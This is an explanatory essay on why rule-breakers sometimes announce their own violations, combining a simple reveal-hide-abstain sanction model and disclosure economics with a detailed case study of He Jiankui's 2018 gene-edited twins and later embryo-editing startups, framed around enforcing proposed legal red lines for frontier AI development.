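# Breaches that reveal themselves: from He Jiankui's edited babies to frontier AI announcements

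## Why someone who breaks a ban might announce it

People who break rules usually try to hide it, but some publicise it. In 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from gene-edited embryos, an experiment that Chinese regulations arguably prohibited. He had hired a public relations specialist to help present it to the world, according to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019).

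A *self-revealing breach* is a violation that becomes known because the violator discloses it, or leaves a record while preparing to, in pursuit of credit, publication, deterrence or investment. In *independent detection*, someone else discovers the breach, such as an inspector, a journalist, a spy agency, an insider or a victim. The difference matters to anyone designing a ban because inspectors cost money and meet resistance, while a violator's announcement costs the authority nothing.

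Artificial intelligence has made this a practical question. A *frontier model* is an AI model among the most capable of its day, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some researchers and politicians want *red lines* for AI, meaning activities or capabilities that the law would prohibit outright, such as systems that copy themselves onto other computers without permission. They argue that a few of the possible harms are so large, or so hard to reverse, that punishment afterwards would come too late. Such a ban would be hard to police from outside, because training happens on private computers that also do lawful work. Yet the same companies regularly publish test scores, proofs and demonstrations, because customers, investors and recruits respond to them. How far could regulators rely on these announcements to detect breaches?

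### Act, capability and method

An announcement can disclose three separate things. The first is the act, such as a doctor transferring an edited embryo, a state setting off a bomb, or a company training a model larger than the rules allow. The second is the capability the act demonstrates, such as producing a live baby from an edited human embryo. The third is the method, meaning the procedure, materials and data someone else would need to check or repeat the act.

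Violators get credit mostly for the capability they demonstrate, but they are punished for the act that produced it, and their rivals want the method. A violator who could choose what to reveal would therefore publish the capability, stay vague about the act and keep the method secret. Whether that is possible depends on the ban. A scientist cannot claim credit for creating a gene-edited baby without admitting to the banned act. But if a rule limits how a company may train its models, outsiders may be unable to tell from a published test score whether the company complied.

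### Reveal, hide or abstain

A toy model makes the choice explicit. Let P be what the forbidden deed is worth to the violator if the public knows of it, and K what it is worth if it stays secret. Let q be the probability that someone uncovers a hidden breach anyway, and S the sanction, on the same scale as P and K. Then:

- revealing pays P − S
- hiding pays K − qS
- abstaining pays 0

Suppose, with arbitrary numbers for illustration, that P = 10, K = 4 and q = 0.2. Revealing the breach is better for the violator than hiding it when 10 − S is greater than 4 − 0.2S, which is true for any sanction below 7.5. Between 7.5 and 20, the violator does better to hide it. Above 20, 4 − 0.2S is negative, so the violator does better not to break the ban at all.

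Now suppose that inspectors improve and q rises to 0.5. Hiding then yields 4 − 0.5S, which falls to zero when S reaches 8, and revealing yields more at any S below 8. The violator therefore no longer hides at any S, but reveals when S is below 10 and abstains when it is above 10.

| Sanction S | Reveal | Hide, q = 0.2 | Best choice, q = 0.2 | Hide, q = 0.5 | Best choice, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
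| 5 | 5 | 3 | reveal | 1.5 | reveal |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 | hide | −0.5 | reveal |
| 15 | −5 | 1 | hide | −3.5 | abstain |
| 25 | −15 | −1 | abstain | −8.5 | abstain |

The general condition takes one more step. Revealing and hiding pay the same at S = (P − K)/(1 − q), and hiding stops paying at S = K/q. So there is a range of sanctions in which hiding is best only if (P − K)/(1 − q) is smaller than K/q, which simplifies to

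K > qP.

The deed's value if kept secret (K) has to exceed its value if made public (P) multiplied by the chance of discovery (q). If P = 10 and K = 4, this holds only when q is below 0.4.

Two things follow. A stiffer sanction can cost the authority information without preventing anything. At S = 7 this violator goes ahead and announces it; at S = 8 the violator still goes ahead, and the authority finds out one time in five. (A real population of would-be violators has a spread of Ps and Ks, so the same increase would stop some of them and silence others.)

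The choice also depends on K. A scientist who wants to be first gains little from a discovery that nobody hears of. If K is 1 and q is 0.2, then qP is 2, the condition fails, and the scientist either announces or abstains. A company that can use a forbidden model internally gains much more from a secret breach. If K is 9 and q is still 0.2, hiding is the best choice for every sanction between 1.25 and 45. Even at q = 0.5, it is best between 2 and 18. How much a ban on some AI activity can benefit from publicity depends largely on the size of K.

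Real violators can depart from the model by overestimating P. P is a forecast, and a person deep in a project may expect applause that never comes. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the gene-editing tool CRISPR who met the biophysicist He Jiankui a few hours after the news broke, told Science that he seemed surprised by the mounting criticism. Violators who overestimate P will come forward under sanctions that would have kept a better judge of the audience silent. Their overconfidence helps the authority find out about breaches, but it also makes people more likely to commit them.

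The violator also has to choose more than once. Anyone who plans an announcement hides first, sometimes for a long while, and a leak can come in between. Even when everything goes to plan, the authority learns of the breach only after it has happened. Fear of coming second to rivals is a reason to announce early, but announcing also shows them that the thing is possible. S may fall partly on colleagues who never had a share in P, which gives them reason to talk the violator out of it or to inform.

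### Why holders of good news disclose it

The model takes P as given, but economists have a theory of where it comes from, developed for sellers and buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know only that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can stay silent but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. So the seller does best to state the true number, even to customers who will never come back.

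Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a "persuasion game". A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only what is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Economists call the process unraveling. The seller with the best product discloses to stand apart from the rest, then the best of those still silent has the same reason to disclose, and so on.

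The same logic applies to capabilities, with investors, journal editors or a hostile state in place of the buyer. If a laboratory says nothing about what it can do, it appears unable to do much.

The result holds only under strong conditions, however. In Grossman's version, the claim must be easy to make and to verify afterwards. A doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" has disclosed nothing, because no one can check it. A violator who wants credit for a capability therefore often has to release enough of the method, or of the raw evidence, for others to believe it. Milgrom's buyer must be able to tell that the salesman is holding something back. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality, and that buyers draw the right conclusion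 from silence. Any of them can fail. They note that restaurants have not usually disclosed their hygiene reports until regulation compelled them to.

The assumption that people treat silence as bad news often fails in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which receivers had to guess senders' private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average.

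Under a ban, a violator who discloses a breach faces a sanction, which affects who comes forward. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) restates a 1983 result by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia that when disclosure carries a fixed cost, the news has to be good enough to justify it, and the threshold rises with the cost. The same happens in the toy model. With K = 4 and q = 0.2, a violator facing a sanction of 5 reveals the breach only if P is at least 8, and one facing a sanction of 10 only if P is at least 12. The breaches that violators reveal will therefore tend to be the spectacular ones, and they are a poor guide to how many dull ones there have been.

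Silence is also less revealing under a ban. Every one of Grossman's sellers has a box, so a seller who keeps quiet about the contents is hiding a low number. But most people who keep quiet about a forbidden experiment have not done one, so an audience has no reason to think worse of them, and a violator can stay silent too without drawing suspicion. The sceptical inference that drives unraveling starts only if the audience already has grounds to believe that the experiment took place.

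### Spending on concealment

So far q has been a fixed number, but violators can influence it. The traditional economics of law enforcement, dating from Gary Becker's work in 1968, recommends very high fines and rare inspections, because doubling the fine and halving the inspections saves money and leaves the expected penalty unchanged. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) lets offenders spend resources to avoid getting caught. That spending is a cost to society, and once it is counted, the highest possible fine is no longer necessarily best.

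In the toy model, suppose that the violator with P = 10 and K = 4 can take a precaution that lowers the payoff by 1 and cuts q from 0.2 to 0.1. The payoff from hiding is then 3 − 0.1S, which is better than careless hiding once S passes 10 and stays positive until S reaches 30. A sanction of 25, which was enough to deter the violator without the precaution, no longer is, and the violator is better hidden at 25 than at 9.

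Other theorists have found stronger effects. *Deterrence and avoidance* presents a model in which harsher punishment or stricter enforcement can increase crime when avoidance is possible. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extends Malik's analysis and finds that a more repressive policy can lead to fewer arrests and more crime. But Langlais also finds that the maximum fine is still efficient whenever offenders' avoidance efforts respond more to how often sanctions are imposed than to how severe they are. These theoretical results establish that heavy sanctions can push violators to hide better, but not how often this happens.

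### Lower penalties for those who come forward

An authority can encourage violators to report themselves by reducing the sanction for those who do. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the reduction must be. In its basic model, a person who commits a harmful act and reports it pays a sanction r for certain, while one who stays silent pays S with probability q. People report if r is no more than qS. If r equals qS, the same people commit the act as before, because the expected sanction is unchanged. The authority no longer has to investigate those who report, and people who dislike risk are better off because they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

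In that model, the act is worth the same to the offender whether or not anyone knows of it, so P equals K. A violator who wants fame gains an extra P − K by speaking, and will report whenever the reduced sanction r is no more than (P − K) + qS. With P = 10, K = 4, q = 0.2 and S = 15, Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives a reduced sanction of 3, but this violator would report at any sanction up to 9.

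The Kaplow–Shavell discount can cause a violation that would not otherwise have happened. At S = 25, the violator in the original example abstains. With the discount, the penalty for confessing falls to 5, and announcing the breach yields a net gain of 10 − 5 = 5. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme is designed for harms such as pollution, where people who gain enough from the act may go ahead and pay for it. A ban is supposed to stop everyone, so it needs two separate penalties. The penalty must be at least P for a breach that the violator announces and at least K/q for one that somebody else uncovers, which here means 10 and 20. Confession can still halve the penalty, provided that what remains cancels the whole value of the publicity. The authority can also reduce P itself, for example by getting journals to refuse the paper.

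Kaplow and Shavell also ask why so many offenders stay silent. The usual discount for self-reporting may be too small, given how rarely anyone gets caught. Some offenders underestimate the risk or the penalty, and some know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. Others don't know they have broken a rule, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is on the list of regulated toxic substances. Staying ignorant can also be a way to avoid having to disclose. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to collect less information, and give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results. An AI developer required to report every dangerous capability it finds in its models would have a similar reason to run fewer tests.

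## He Jiankui's edited babies, 2018

CRISPR is a tool, adapted from the immune systems of bacteria, that lets biologists cut DNA at a chosen point to disable a gene or insert another. When doctors edit the cells of a sick adult, the patient's children don't inherit the change. *Germline editing* changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the resulting person can pass the change on to children. He Jiankui targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein on the surface of immune cells that HIV uses to enter them. People without a working copy seem to be highly resistant to the virus. The natural mutation that disables the gene is fairly common in parts of northern Europe but absent in China, and he wanted to produce the same effect in Chinese embryos.

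The volunteers were couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Marilynn Marchione of the Associated Press (AP) described the procedure in the first detailed account of the experiment. The team washed the men's sperm to remove the fluid that can carry HIV, injected a single sperm into each egg, and then added the editing tool. Three to five days later, they took a few cells from each embryo to check for the edit. He Jiankui reported that the edit had worked in 16 of 22 embryos. The team used 11 embryos in six attempts before a woman became pregnant with twins. Washing the sperm already protects a child from the father's virus. The edit was meant to prevent infection later in life, which can be done by simpler means. People who lack normal CCR5 genes also run a higher risk of catching West Nile virus and of dying from flu.

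### A ban with a small fine

Since 2003, China's national norms for assisted reproduction, the National Health Commission's *人类辅助生殖技术规范*, have prohibited genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction. The ban is item nine of the conduct rules for fertility-clinic staff. It was a response to a public announcement. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of how countries regulate new fertility techniques, describes a 2003 conference abstract that unexpectedly reported that a woman in China had become pregnant after doctors transferred genetic material between fertilised eggs. The health ministry swiftly issued guidelines against that technique and gene editing.

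The regulation behind the norms, the Chinese Ministry of Health's *人类辅助生殖技术管理办法* (2001), sets the penalties. A clinic that breaks the norms faces a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300 in 2018), and the staff responsible face disciplinary measures. Prosecution is possible only if the conduct is also a crime. A separate set of ethical principles for stem-cell research, also from 2003, rules out implanting a genetically modified embryo. But *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes those principles as non-binding, and *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) notes that breaking them carried no specific charge or sentence. Marchione reported that China outlawed human cloning but not specifically gene editing. That overlooks item nine, though it is doubtful whether the norms had the force of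 law.

On paper, then, the sanction in the toy model (S) was tiny, and He Jiankui valued a public success (P) very highly. His application for ethics approval compared the project with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), whose developer won a Nobel Prize. A secret success (K) was worth little to him, since even the businesses he had in mind, such as a clinic for medical tourists, would have needed customers who knew what he had done. In the model, a violator with these values announces the breach. But the actual penalty was far harsher than the written one. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, a hundred times the regulation's maximum, for practising medicine without a licence.

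### What he hid

The government of Guangdong province investigated, and the state news agency Xinhua reported its findings in January 2019. According to Chen and colleagues' account of the findings, He Jiankui assembled a team in June 2016, deliberately evaded supervision, and recruited eight couples from March 2017 using forged ethics papers. Chinese rules bar people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in the couples' place.

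Larson (2018), in *Gene-editing Chinese scientist kept much of his work secret*, reports that some of the medical staff believed they were assisting with ordinary IVF and an extra step of mapping the embryos' genomes. The consent forms referred to an "AIDS vaccine development" program. He Jiankui and Michael Deem, his former doctoral adviser at Rice University in Texas, told Marchione that they had kept staff uninformed to keep the participants' HIV status private.

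The evidence is contradictory on whether the ethics certificate was fake, as Xinhua said. An application dated March 2017 lists seven members of the ethics committee at Shenzhen's HarMoniCare hospital as signatories. The committee's head, Lin Zhitong, told the AP before the story broke, "We think this is ethical." The hospital later denied that the committee had ever met on the matter, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's remark, and suggested that someone had forged the signatures. HarMoniCare was not one of the four hospitals that He Jiankui named as providing embryos or attempting the pregnancies. When Science examined the affair in August 2019, investigators had released no proof of forgery.

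His employer, the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, said it had been unaware of the project. He had been on leave from teaching since early 2018. The provincial inquiry found that he had raised the money himself, and he told an audience in Hong Kong that it came from his savings and university start-up funds. But Williams reports in *CRISPR Babies Trial May Have Been Government Funded* that an investigation by the health news site STAT found trial documents naming government funding as a source. This claim, made in his own paperwork, does not prove that any official understood the experiment. However, the university and the government both had reason to say they knew nothing, and no outside inquiry has tested their accounts.

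### The people who knew

He Jiankui was much more open with people whose help or approval he wanted. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing before the news became public. The table draws on interviews and emails obtained by Science, the AP, The New York Times and MIT Technology Review.

| Confidant | What he or she learned | Response |
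|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, Stanford bioengineer and former supervisor | The plan in August 2016, the pregnancy in April 2018, the birth in October 2018 | Called it a terrible idea, then advised getting ethics approval and later submitting to a journal |
| Michael Deem, Rice University | Watched a consent meeting in June 2017 | Told the AP that the participants understood the risks |
| Rudolf Jaenisch, MIT biologist | The plan, before any pregnancy | Said the idea was "nuts" and heard no more about it |
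| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | The plan in August 2017 | Urged attention to the ethics and approached investors for a related company |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford bioethicist | The ambition, but not that the trial had begun | Tried repeatedly to slow him down |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford paediatric oncologist | In January 2018, that an ethics panel had approved the study | Rebuked him for at least half an hour and assumed he would stop |
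| Bill Efcavitch, adviser to He Jiankui's company Direct Genomics | The plan early on, the pregnancy in April 2018 | Warned of the risk to his career and privately hoped the attempt would fail |
| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and adviser to the same company | The pregnancy in April 2018 | Objected by email and asked not to hear more |

Most of these accounts come from the confidants themselves, after the scandal, when they had every reason to stress their objections. Contemporary emails are a useful check. The New York Times' *Gene-Edited Babies* drew on Quake's correspondence, in which Quake wished He Jiankui luck and called the pregnancy "quite an achievement"; none of the emails told him to stop. Mello's emails, which the AP obtained through a public records request, do contain a clear objection: "You are risking the health of the child you are editing." But Associated Press' *US Nobelist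 stayed on as adviser to Chinese scientist He Jiankui's firm* adds that Mello remained an adviser for another eight months, until just after the births became public. (The experiment was not a company project.)

Deem's role is still in dispute. Deem's lawyers denied that Deem had met the parents of the edited children or anyone else whose embryos the team edited. A 2022 update to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a STAT report that Deem regularly received data on the research subjects during the trial. The lawyers also denied this.

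None of them raised a public alarm, partly because several had the facts wrong. Porteus thought the rebuke had worked. Hurlbut did not know that the man he was counselling had already begun the study. Quake believed that a hospital ethics committee had approved it and was responsible for supervising it. He Jiankui encouraged these mistakes by telling each person only part of the story and by cutting off contact with some critics.

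Others took the news calmly. In April 2018 Quake forwarded the news of the pregnancy to a senior gene-editing expert, who replied that they had assumed it had already happened somewhere. In October Quake texted another prominent scientist about the birth and got a similarly calm answer. A US National Academies committee had already concluded, in a report in early 2017, that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. He Jiankui's project met few of them, but he later told the bioethicist Alta Charo, who had helped write the report, that he had complied with them all.

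It was also unclear whom to tell. Quake remarked that the expert had not suggested notifying "the mythical science police". Most of the confidants lived abroad and may not have known which Chinese authority was responsible. To fill this gap, *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed an international channel for such reports. Chen and colleagues add that scientists usually treat letters from colleagues as confidential, and that anyone who broke that confidence risked being seen as an uncooperative troublemaker.

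Speaking up would have had immediate harmful consequences for the confidants, and almost nobody expected to be penalized for staying quiet. Universities investigated Quake and Deem only after the news was out. Some confidants also had business ties to He Jiankui. Deem owned a small stake in his companies, and Direct Genomics had licensed a sequencing technique that Quake invented.

### The registry entry

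The twins arrived prematurely in mid-October 2018. He Jiankui emailed Quake the news and asked for confidentiality and advice on "how to announce the result". Ferrell had planned to release a journal paper and an exclusive AP story together, a month or two after an international genome-editing summit opening in Hong Kong on 27 November. But in a text message that Science obtained, He Jiankui wrote that he had decided to announce the birth around 20 November. Ferrell and the laboratory asked Quake to intervene. Quake urged him to let a journal review the paper first, and to confide only in key experts in Hong Kong. He Jiankui replied that if he waited six months, people would accuse a Chinese scientist of hiding a baby.

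He Jiankui did take the advice to submit. Nature had his manuscript, "Birth of Twins After Genome Editing for HIV Resistance", by about 19 November, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019). Nature requires authors to enter any clinical trial in a public registry before they submit. So on 8 November, 17 months after the first consent meeting, he had posted an entry on the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry with a description of the trial, its ethics approval and key genetic data. Ferrell, whose job was to manage the announcement, did not know about the entry.

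The AP already had the story. Easton recounts in *‘Aggressive but delicate’ reporting produces gene-editing exclusive* that a source told Marchione about the experiment, and reporters in the United States and China then spent weeks on it. The AP refused to publish without data that outside experts could assess, so He Jiankui handed over his manuscripts and let photographers into his laboratory. The AP showed the manuscripts in confidence to at least three senior American researchers. One of them, the gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru, saw signs that the editing had gone wrong, and spent Thanksgiving making excuses to friends and relatives who asked what the matter was.

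Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review published first, on 25 November. His article, reprinted with annotations in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2019), relied on the registry documents. These described a study in which doctors would transfer edited embryos into women, and included results of genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. Regalado could not confirm whether any pregnancy had led to a birth, and He Jiankui declined to comment when Regalado phoned him.

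Within hours, He Jiankui let the AP publish its story, and he and Ferrell posted five unfinished videos on YouTube. The videos were in English, which the bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie took as a sign that He Jiankui wanted international attention. Chinese state media celebrated at first, and the People's Daily website hailed "a historical breakthrough" before deleting the item. By the end of the next day his university had disowned the work, the National Health Commission had ordered an investigation, and more than 100 Chinese scientists had signed a declaration calling the research "crazy".

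On 28 November he spoke at the Hong Kong summit, after its organisers had pressed him to disclose everything. He apologised that the results had "leaked unexpectedly", showed data from the manuscript for 20 minutes, and answered questions for another 40. He also revealed that a second woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. Two days earlier, the AP had reported only one pregnancy and described further attempts as on hold.

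He Jiankui's wish to publish in a leading journal therefore led to the registry entry that exposed him. Quake's advice to do things properly and keep quiet in the meantime helped bring this about. But the entry exposed the experiment only a month or two earlier than Ferrell's plan would have, and five days later than the date He Jiankui had first chosen. The AP was also ready to publish. The entry had more effect on who controlled the announcement. The world heard of the experiment from a reporter, before a journal had vetted it and before the publicist had finished the videos.

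The discovery also depended on somebody reading the entry, which had been online for 17 days when Regalado's article appeared. If He Jiankui had been content to announce his work on YouTube, he would have had no reason to register the trial.

### Why no journal published it

Three people told MIT Technology Review that Nature's editors initially judged the manuscript worth sending to reviewers. The editors cancelled the review on 26 November. Someone who saw part of the correspondence said the reason was the university's statement that it had known nothing of the work.

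Two days later Ferrell asked bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, whether it would take the manuscript quickly. The editors answered that they might reject work that described anything illegal or unethical and needed 48 hours to decide. The editors never heard back. One of them, Richard Sever, later defended having such a limit by comparing the case to a submission from Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor who experimented on twins.

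JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, had sent the paper out for review by 3 December, and one source said the journal had asked for it. The geneticist George Church, one of 11 reviewers (about three times the usual number), said that JAMA rejected the paper in January 2019. Church had defended the goal of protecting people from HIV, but worried that publication could set a precedent for papers with "less-than-ideal human-subjects approval".

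The refusals deprived He Jiankui of much of the value he had expected from going public, but they also kept the evidence from scientists who wanted to check it. JAMA's editor, Howard Bauchner, asked whether a study that was scientifically valid but unethical should "stay in the shadows". MIT Technology Review polled a dozen experts, who all opposed publishing the manuscript in a scholarly journal but all wanted to read it. Musunuru argued for releasing it because its flaws showed how unsafe embryo editing still was. The magazine, which had received drafts from a source, published excerpts in December 2019. The excerpts gave outsiders some of the data without giving He Jiankui a publication to his name, but they could not replace access to the raw evidence.

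### An unconfirmed edit

Chinese investigators and the Shenzhen court treated the births as fact, but no outside scientist has publicly reported testing the twins' DNA to check whether the edit did what He Jiankui claimed. Dana Carroll, a gene-editing researcher at the University of Utah, told MIT Technology Review that this could easily be checked by taking a drop of blood and looking at the CCR5 gene.

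Secrecy around the family made studying the twins difficult from the start. The parents declined interviews, and He Jiankui would not disclose where they lived or where the work took place. According to an insider, the authorities seized his laboratory and data in December 2018, and his team of ten dispersed. Chinese censors removed news stories in which journalists asked about the twins. There is also an ethical objection to pursuing the girls for samples, since they might otherwise grow up without learning that they were part of the experiment.

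His own data indicated that one twin had changes in both copies of CCR5 and the other in only one, which would leave the second girl open to HIV infection. Chen and colleagues point out that neither had the natural mutation known to protect people. Experts who examined the material for the AP saw evidence that at least one twin was a *mosaic*, a patchwork of cells with different changes. Church said that editing only some cells was "almost like not editing at all", because the virus could still infect the others. The manuscript's title mentioned HIV resistance, but the team had never tested for it. They planned to draw blood from the girls later and expose their immune cells to the virus.

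His announcement was therefore good evidence that he had implanted edited embryos, which is enough to open a case under a ban on doing so. But an authority would have learned little from it about how close anyone had come to making HIV-resistant children.

### Too late to prevent the births

About 27 months before the public found out, He Jiankui told Quake that he wanted to be first. In late March 2018, doctors transferred the embryos that became the twins. If Quake, Porteus or anyone else who knew of the plan by then had raised the alarm, they might have prevented that pregnancy. Mello heard too late to prevent it, but the second pregnancy was still in its early stages in late November, so a warning from any confidant over the summer could have prevented that one.

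Chen and colleagues consider it almost certain that earlier disclosure would have ended the experiment, because publicity ended it at once in November 2018. That is a little too confident, because the authorities were then responding to an international scandal over two babies. They might have responded more slowly to a foreign scientist's private warning about a plan that had apparently received a hospital's ethics approval, particularly since China's official media first greeted the result as a triumph. A public accusation would have been more likely to stop the experiment.

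Once he went public, the state could punish him, halt further attempts and rewrite its laws. These measures could not undo the edits already made, which the children may one day pass on. The woman whose pregnancy he disclosed in Hong Kong later gave birth to a third edited baby.

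## Human embryo editing after He's punishment

China responded to the births by raising the penalty from a small fine to prison. In the model of revealing, hiding or abstaining, that change should lead some would-be imitators to abstain and others to hide their work. The behavior of people who have wanted to edit embryos since 2018 partly tests that prediction.

### The new penalties

On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and convicted two of his colleagues. Zhang Renli, who worked at medical institutions in Guangdong, received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan (about $145,000). Qin Jinzhou, from He Jiankui's university, received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. The court concluded that the three had acted for fame and profit. Health authorities barred them for life from working in assisted reproduction.

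The charge against He, practising medicine without a licence, would have been hard to bring against a licensed fertility doctor. Since March 2021, a new article of China's criminal law has covered anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The penalty is a fine plus up to three years in prison in "serious" cases and three to seven years in "especially serious" ones. The article does not define those terms, and it does not apply to scientists who edit embryos only in a dish. Chinese courts can reduce the sentence of an offender who surrenders and confesses, but a press interview or a journal paper would probably not count as surrender. Someone who announces a birth to get the credit therefore risks much the same penalty as someone exposed by an informer.

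Since December 2023, China's ethics rules have required institutions to get a second expert review for research that alters the DNA of human eggs, sperm or embryos, and to register such projects on a national platform. In July 2024, the science ministry's guidelines on human genome editing ruled out clinical research on germline editing for the time being.

### Announcing a plan to get permission

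In June 2019, Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* that he wanted to produce gene-edited babies. He planned to disable CCR5, the gene He Jiankui had targeted, in the embryos of women with HIV who responded poorly to drugs, to prevent the women from infecting their children. Rebrikov soon switched to a form of inherited deafness caused by faults in a gene called GJB2. If both parents have two faulty copies, every embryo inherits the condition, so a clinic cannot select one without it. This gave him a better medical argument than He Jiankui had, although many deaf people object to treating deafness as something to prevent.

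Rebrikov said he would not transfer an embryo without official approval. In October 2019 the Russian health ministry called clinical use premature, siding with the World Health Organization (WHO), whose director-general had asked regulators in all countries in July not to allow such work. Rebrikov continued his laboratory experiments, and no transfer is publicly known.

Rebrikov's case is the best outcome a regulator could hope for, because the authority learned of the plan before any pregnancy and could refuse it. But it is weak evidence about the effect of harsh sentences, because Rebrikov went public six months before the Shenzhen court ruled. He did know by then that He Jiankui had lost his job over the experiment.

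He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and soon began seeking publicity again. That November he announced a new laboratory in Beijing to develop gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In February 2023 he told reporters that Hong Kong had granted him a work visa. Late that night, the Hong Kong government declared the visa invalid and opened a criminal investigation into whether he had lied in his application. In June 2023 he posted a proposal to edit embryos to carry a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's disease. He limited the proposed work to mice and to human embryos that could not develop into a baby, and said he would need government permission and ethics approval first. That September, Wuchang University of Technology, a private college in Wuhan, made him director of its new genetic medicine institute.

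His tone on social media was less cautious. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that the entrepreneur Cathy Tie ran his Twitter account for a while, and quotes posts such as "I literally went to prison for this shit." (The centre campaigns against heritable editing.) Tie, who was his partner until July 2025, said that China would not let him leave the country. He evidently still wanted an audience after prison, but his public plans since then have stopped short of the act the law now punishes.

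Tie then became the most visible advocate of embryo editing in the United States. In August 2025, NPR (2025) described Tie's new company, Manhattan Project, as the first to announce that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Tie wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency". The company, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, stopped work at the end of 2025 after a dispute between its founders. In March 2026, Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics. When Stein visited the New York company for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), published in late September, it was testing its technology on cells. Around the same time, Tie argued for heritable editing in the journal Trends in Genetics, according to an item from The Scientist carried by the Center for Genetics and Society.

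American law gives such a company a reason to seek publicity. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial with edited embryos. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), this effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A company that wants to sell to Americans needs to persuade Congress to drop the rider, which would be hard to do in secret. Manhattan Genomics campaigned on its website to have the rider revised. Origin promises to operate only in the United States and to comply with federal and state rules, although Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal prohibition.

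None of these announcements revealed a breach, because nobody had yet broken a ban. They are more useful to an authority than a confession would be, but they come from people who think they might get permission, and someone who expects a refusal has less reason to ask.

### Raising money in private and looking abroad

By contrast, Preventive, a San Francisco company with the same aim, worked quietly for months after incorporating around the middle of 2025. The Wall Street Journal, which Slashdot's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned in the US* quotes, approached people close to the company that October. Preventive only then announced on its website that it had raised $30 million to explore embryo editing. According to Fortune (2025), its backers include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman.

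Companies need to tell investors what they plan, but they can do so in private conversations, which is how Preventive raised its money. In June 2025 Armstrong advertised an interest in funding embryo editing, but the public learned which company he was backing only after reporters started asking. This secrecy need not reflect fear of punishment, because start-ups often keep quiet about lawful work too, to avoid alerting competitors.

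Katherine Long, a Journal reporter, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the company's executives had privately claimed to have found a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Lucas Harrington, the founder, called that inaccurate and said no baby would be born until research had shown the technology to be safe. He was still publicly arguing for "preventive gene editing" when Piquard profiled the company in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (2026) that May.

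Preventive looked for places where embryo editing is legal, including the United Arab Emirates, according to correspondence the Journal reviewed. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, has considered Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies. Its co-founder Chase Denecke spoke of trials there on adults, which would not be germline editing, but Bloomberg has reported that the company hopes to edit embryos eventually. Undark could not get an on-the-record interview with him in April 2026. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of another biotech company, suggested implanting edited embryos in a foreign country and estimated that with enough funding "you could probably get this done" within 12 to 24 months.

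Taking restricted embryo work abroad was already an option before anyone went to prison for editing embryos. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy whose embryo contained mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, from a donor egg. The same congressional rider blocks that technique, and Zhang's team had carried out the transfer in Mexico. Two years later, He Jiankui discussed a medical-tourism business with Zhang. A scientist who edits embryos in a permissive country can therefore claim the credit, and the home authority finds out but may have no power to punish anyone. Chinese citizens have less to gain from moving, because China's criminal law can apply to them overseas.

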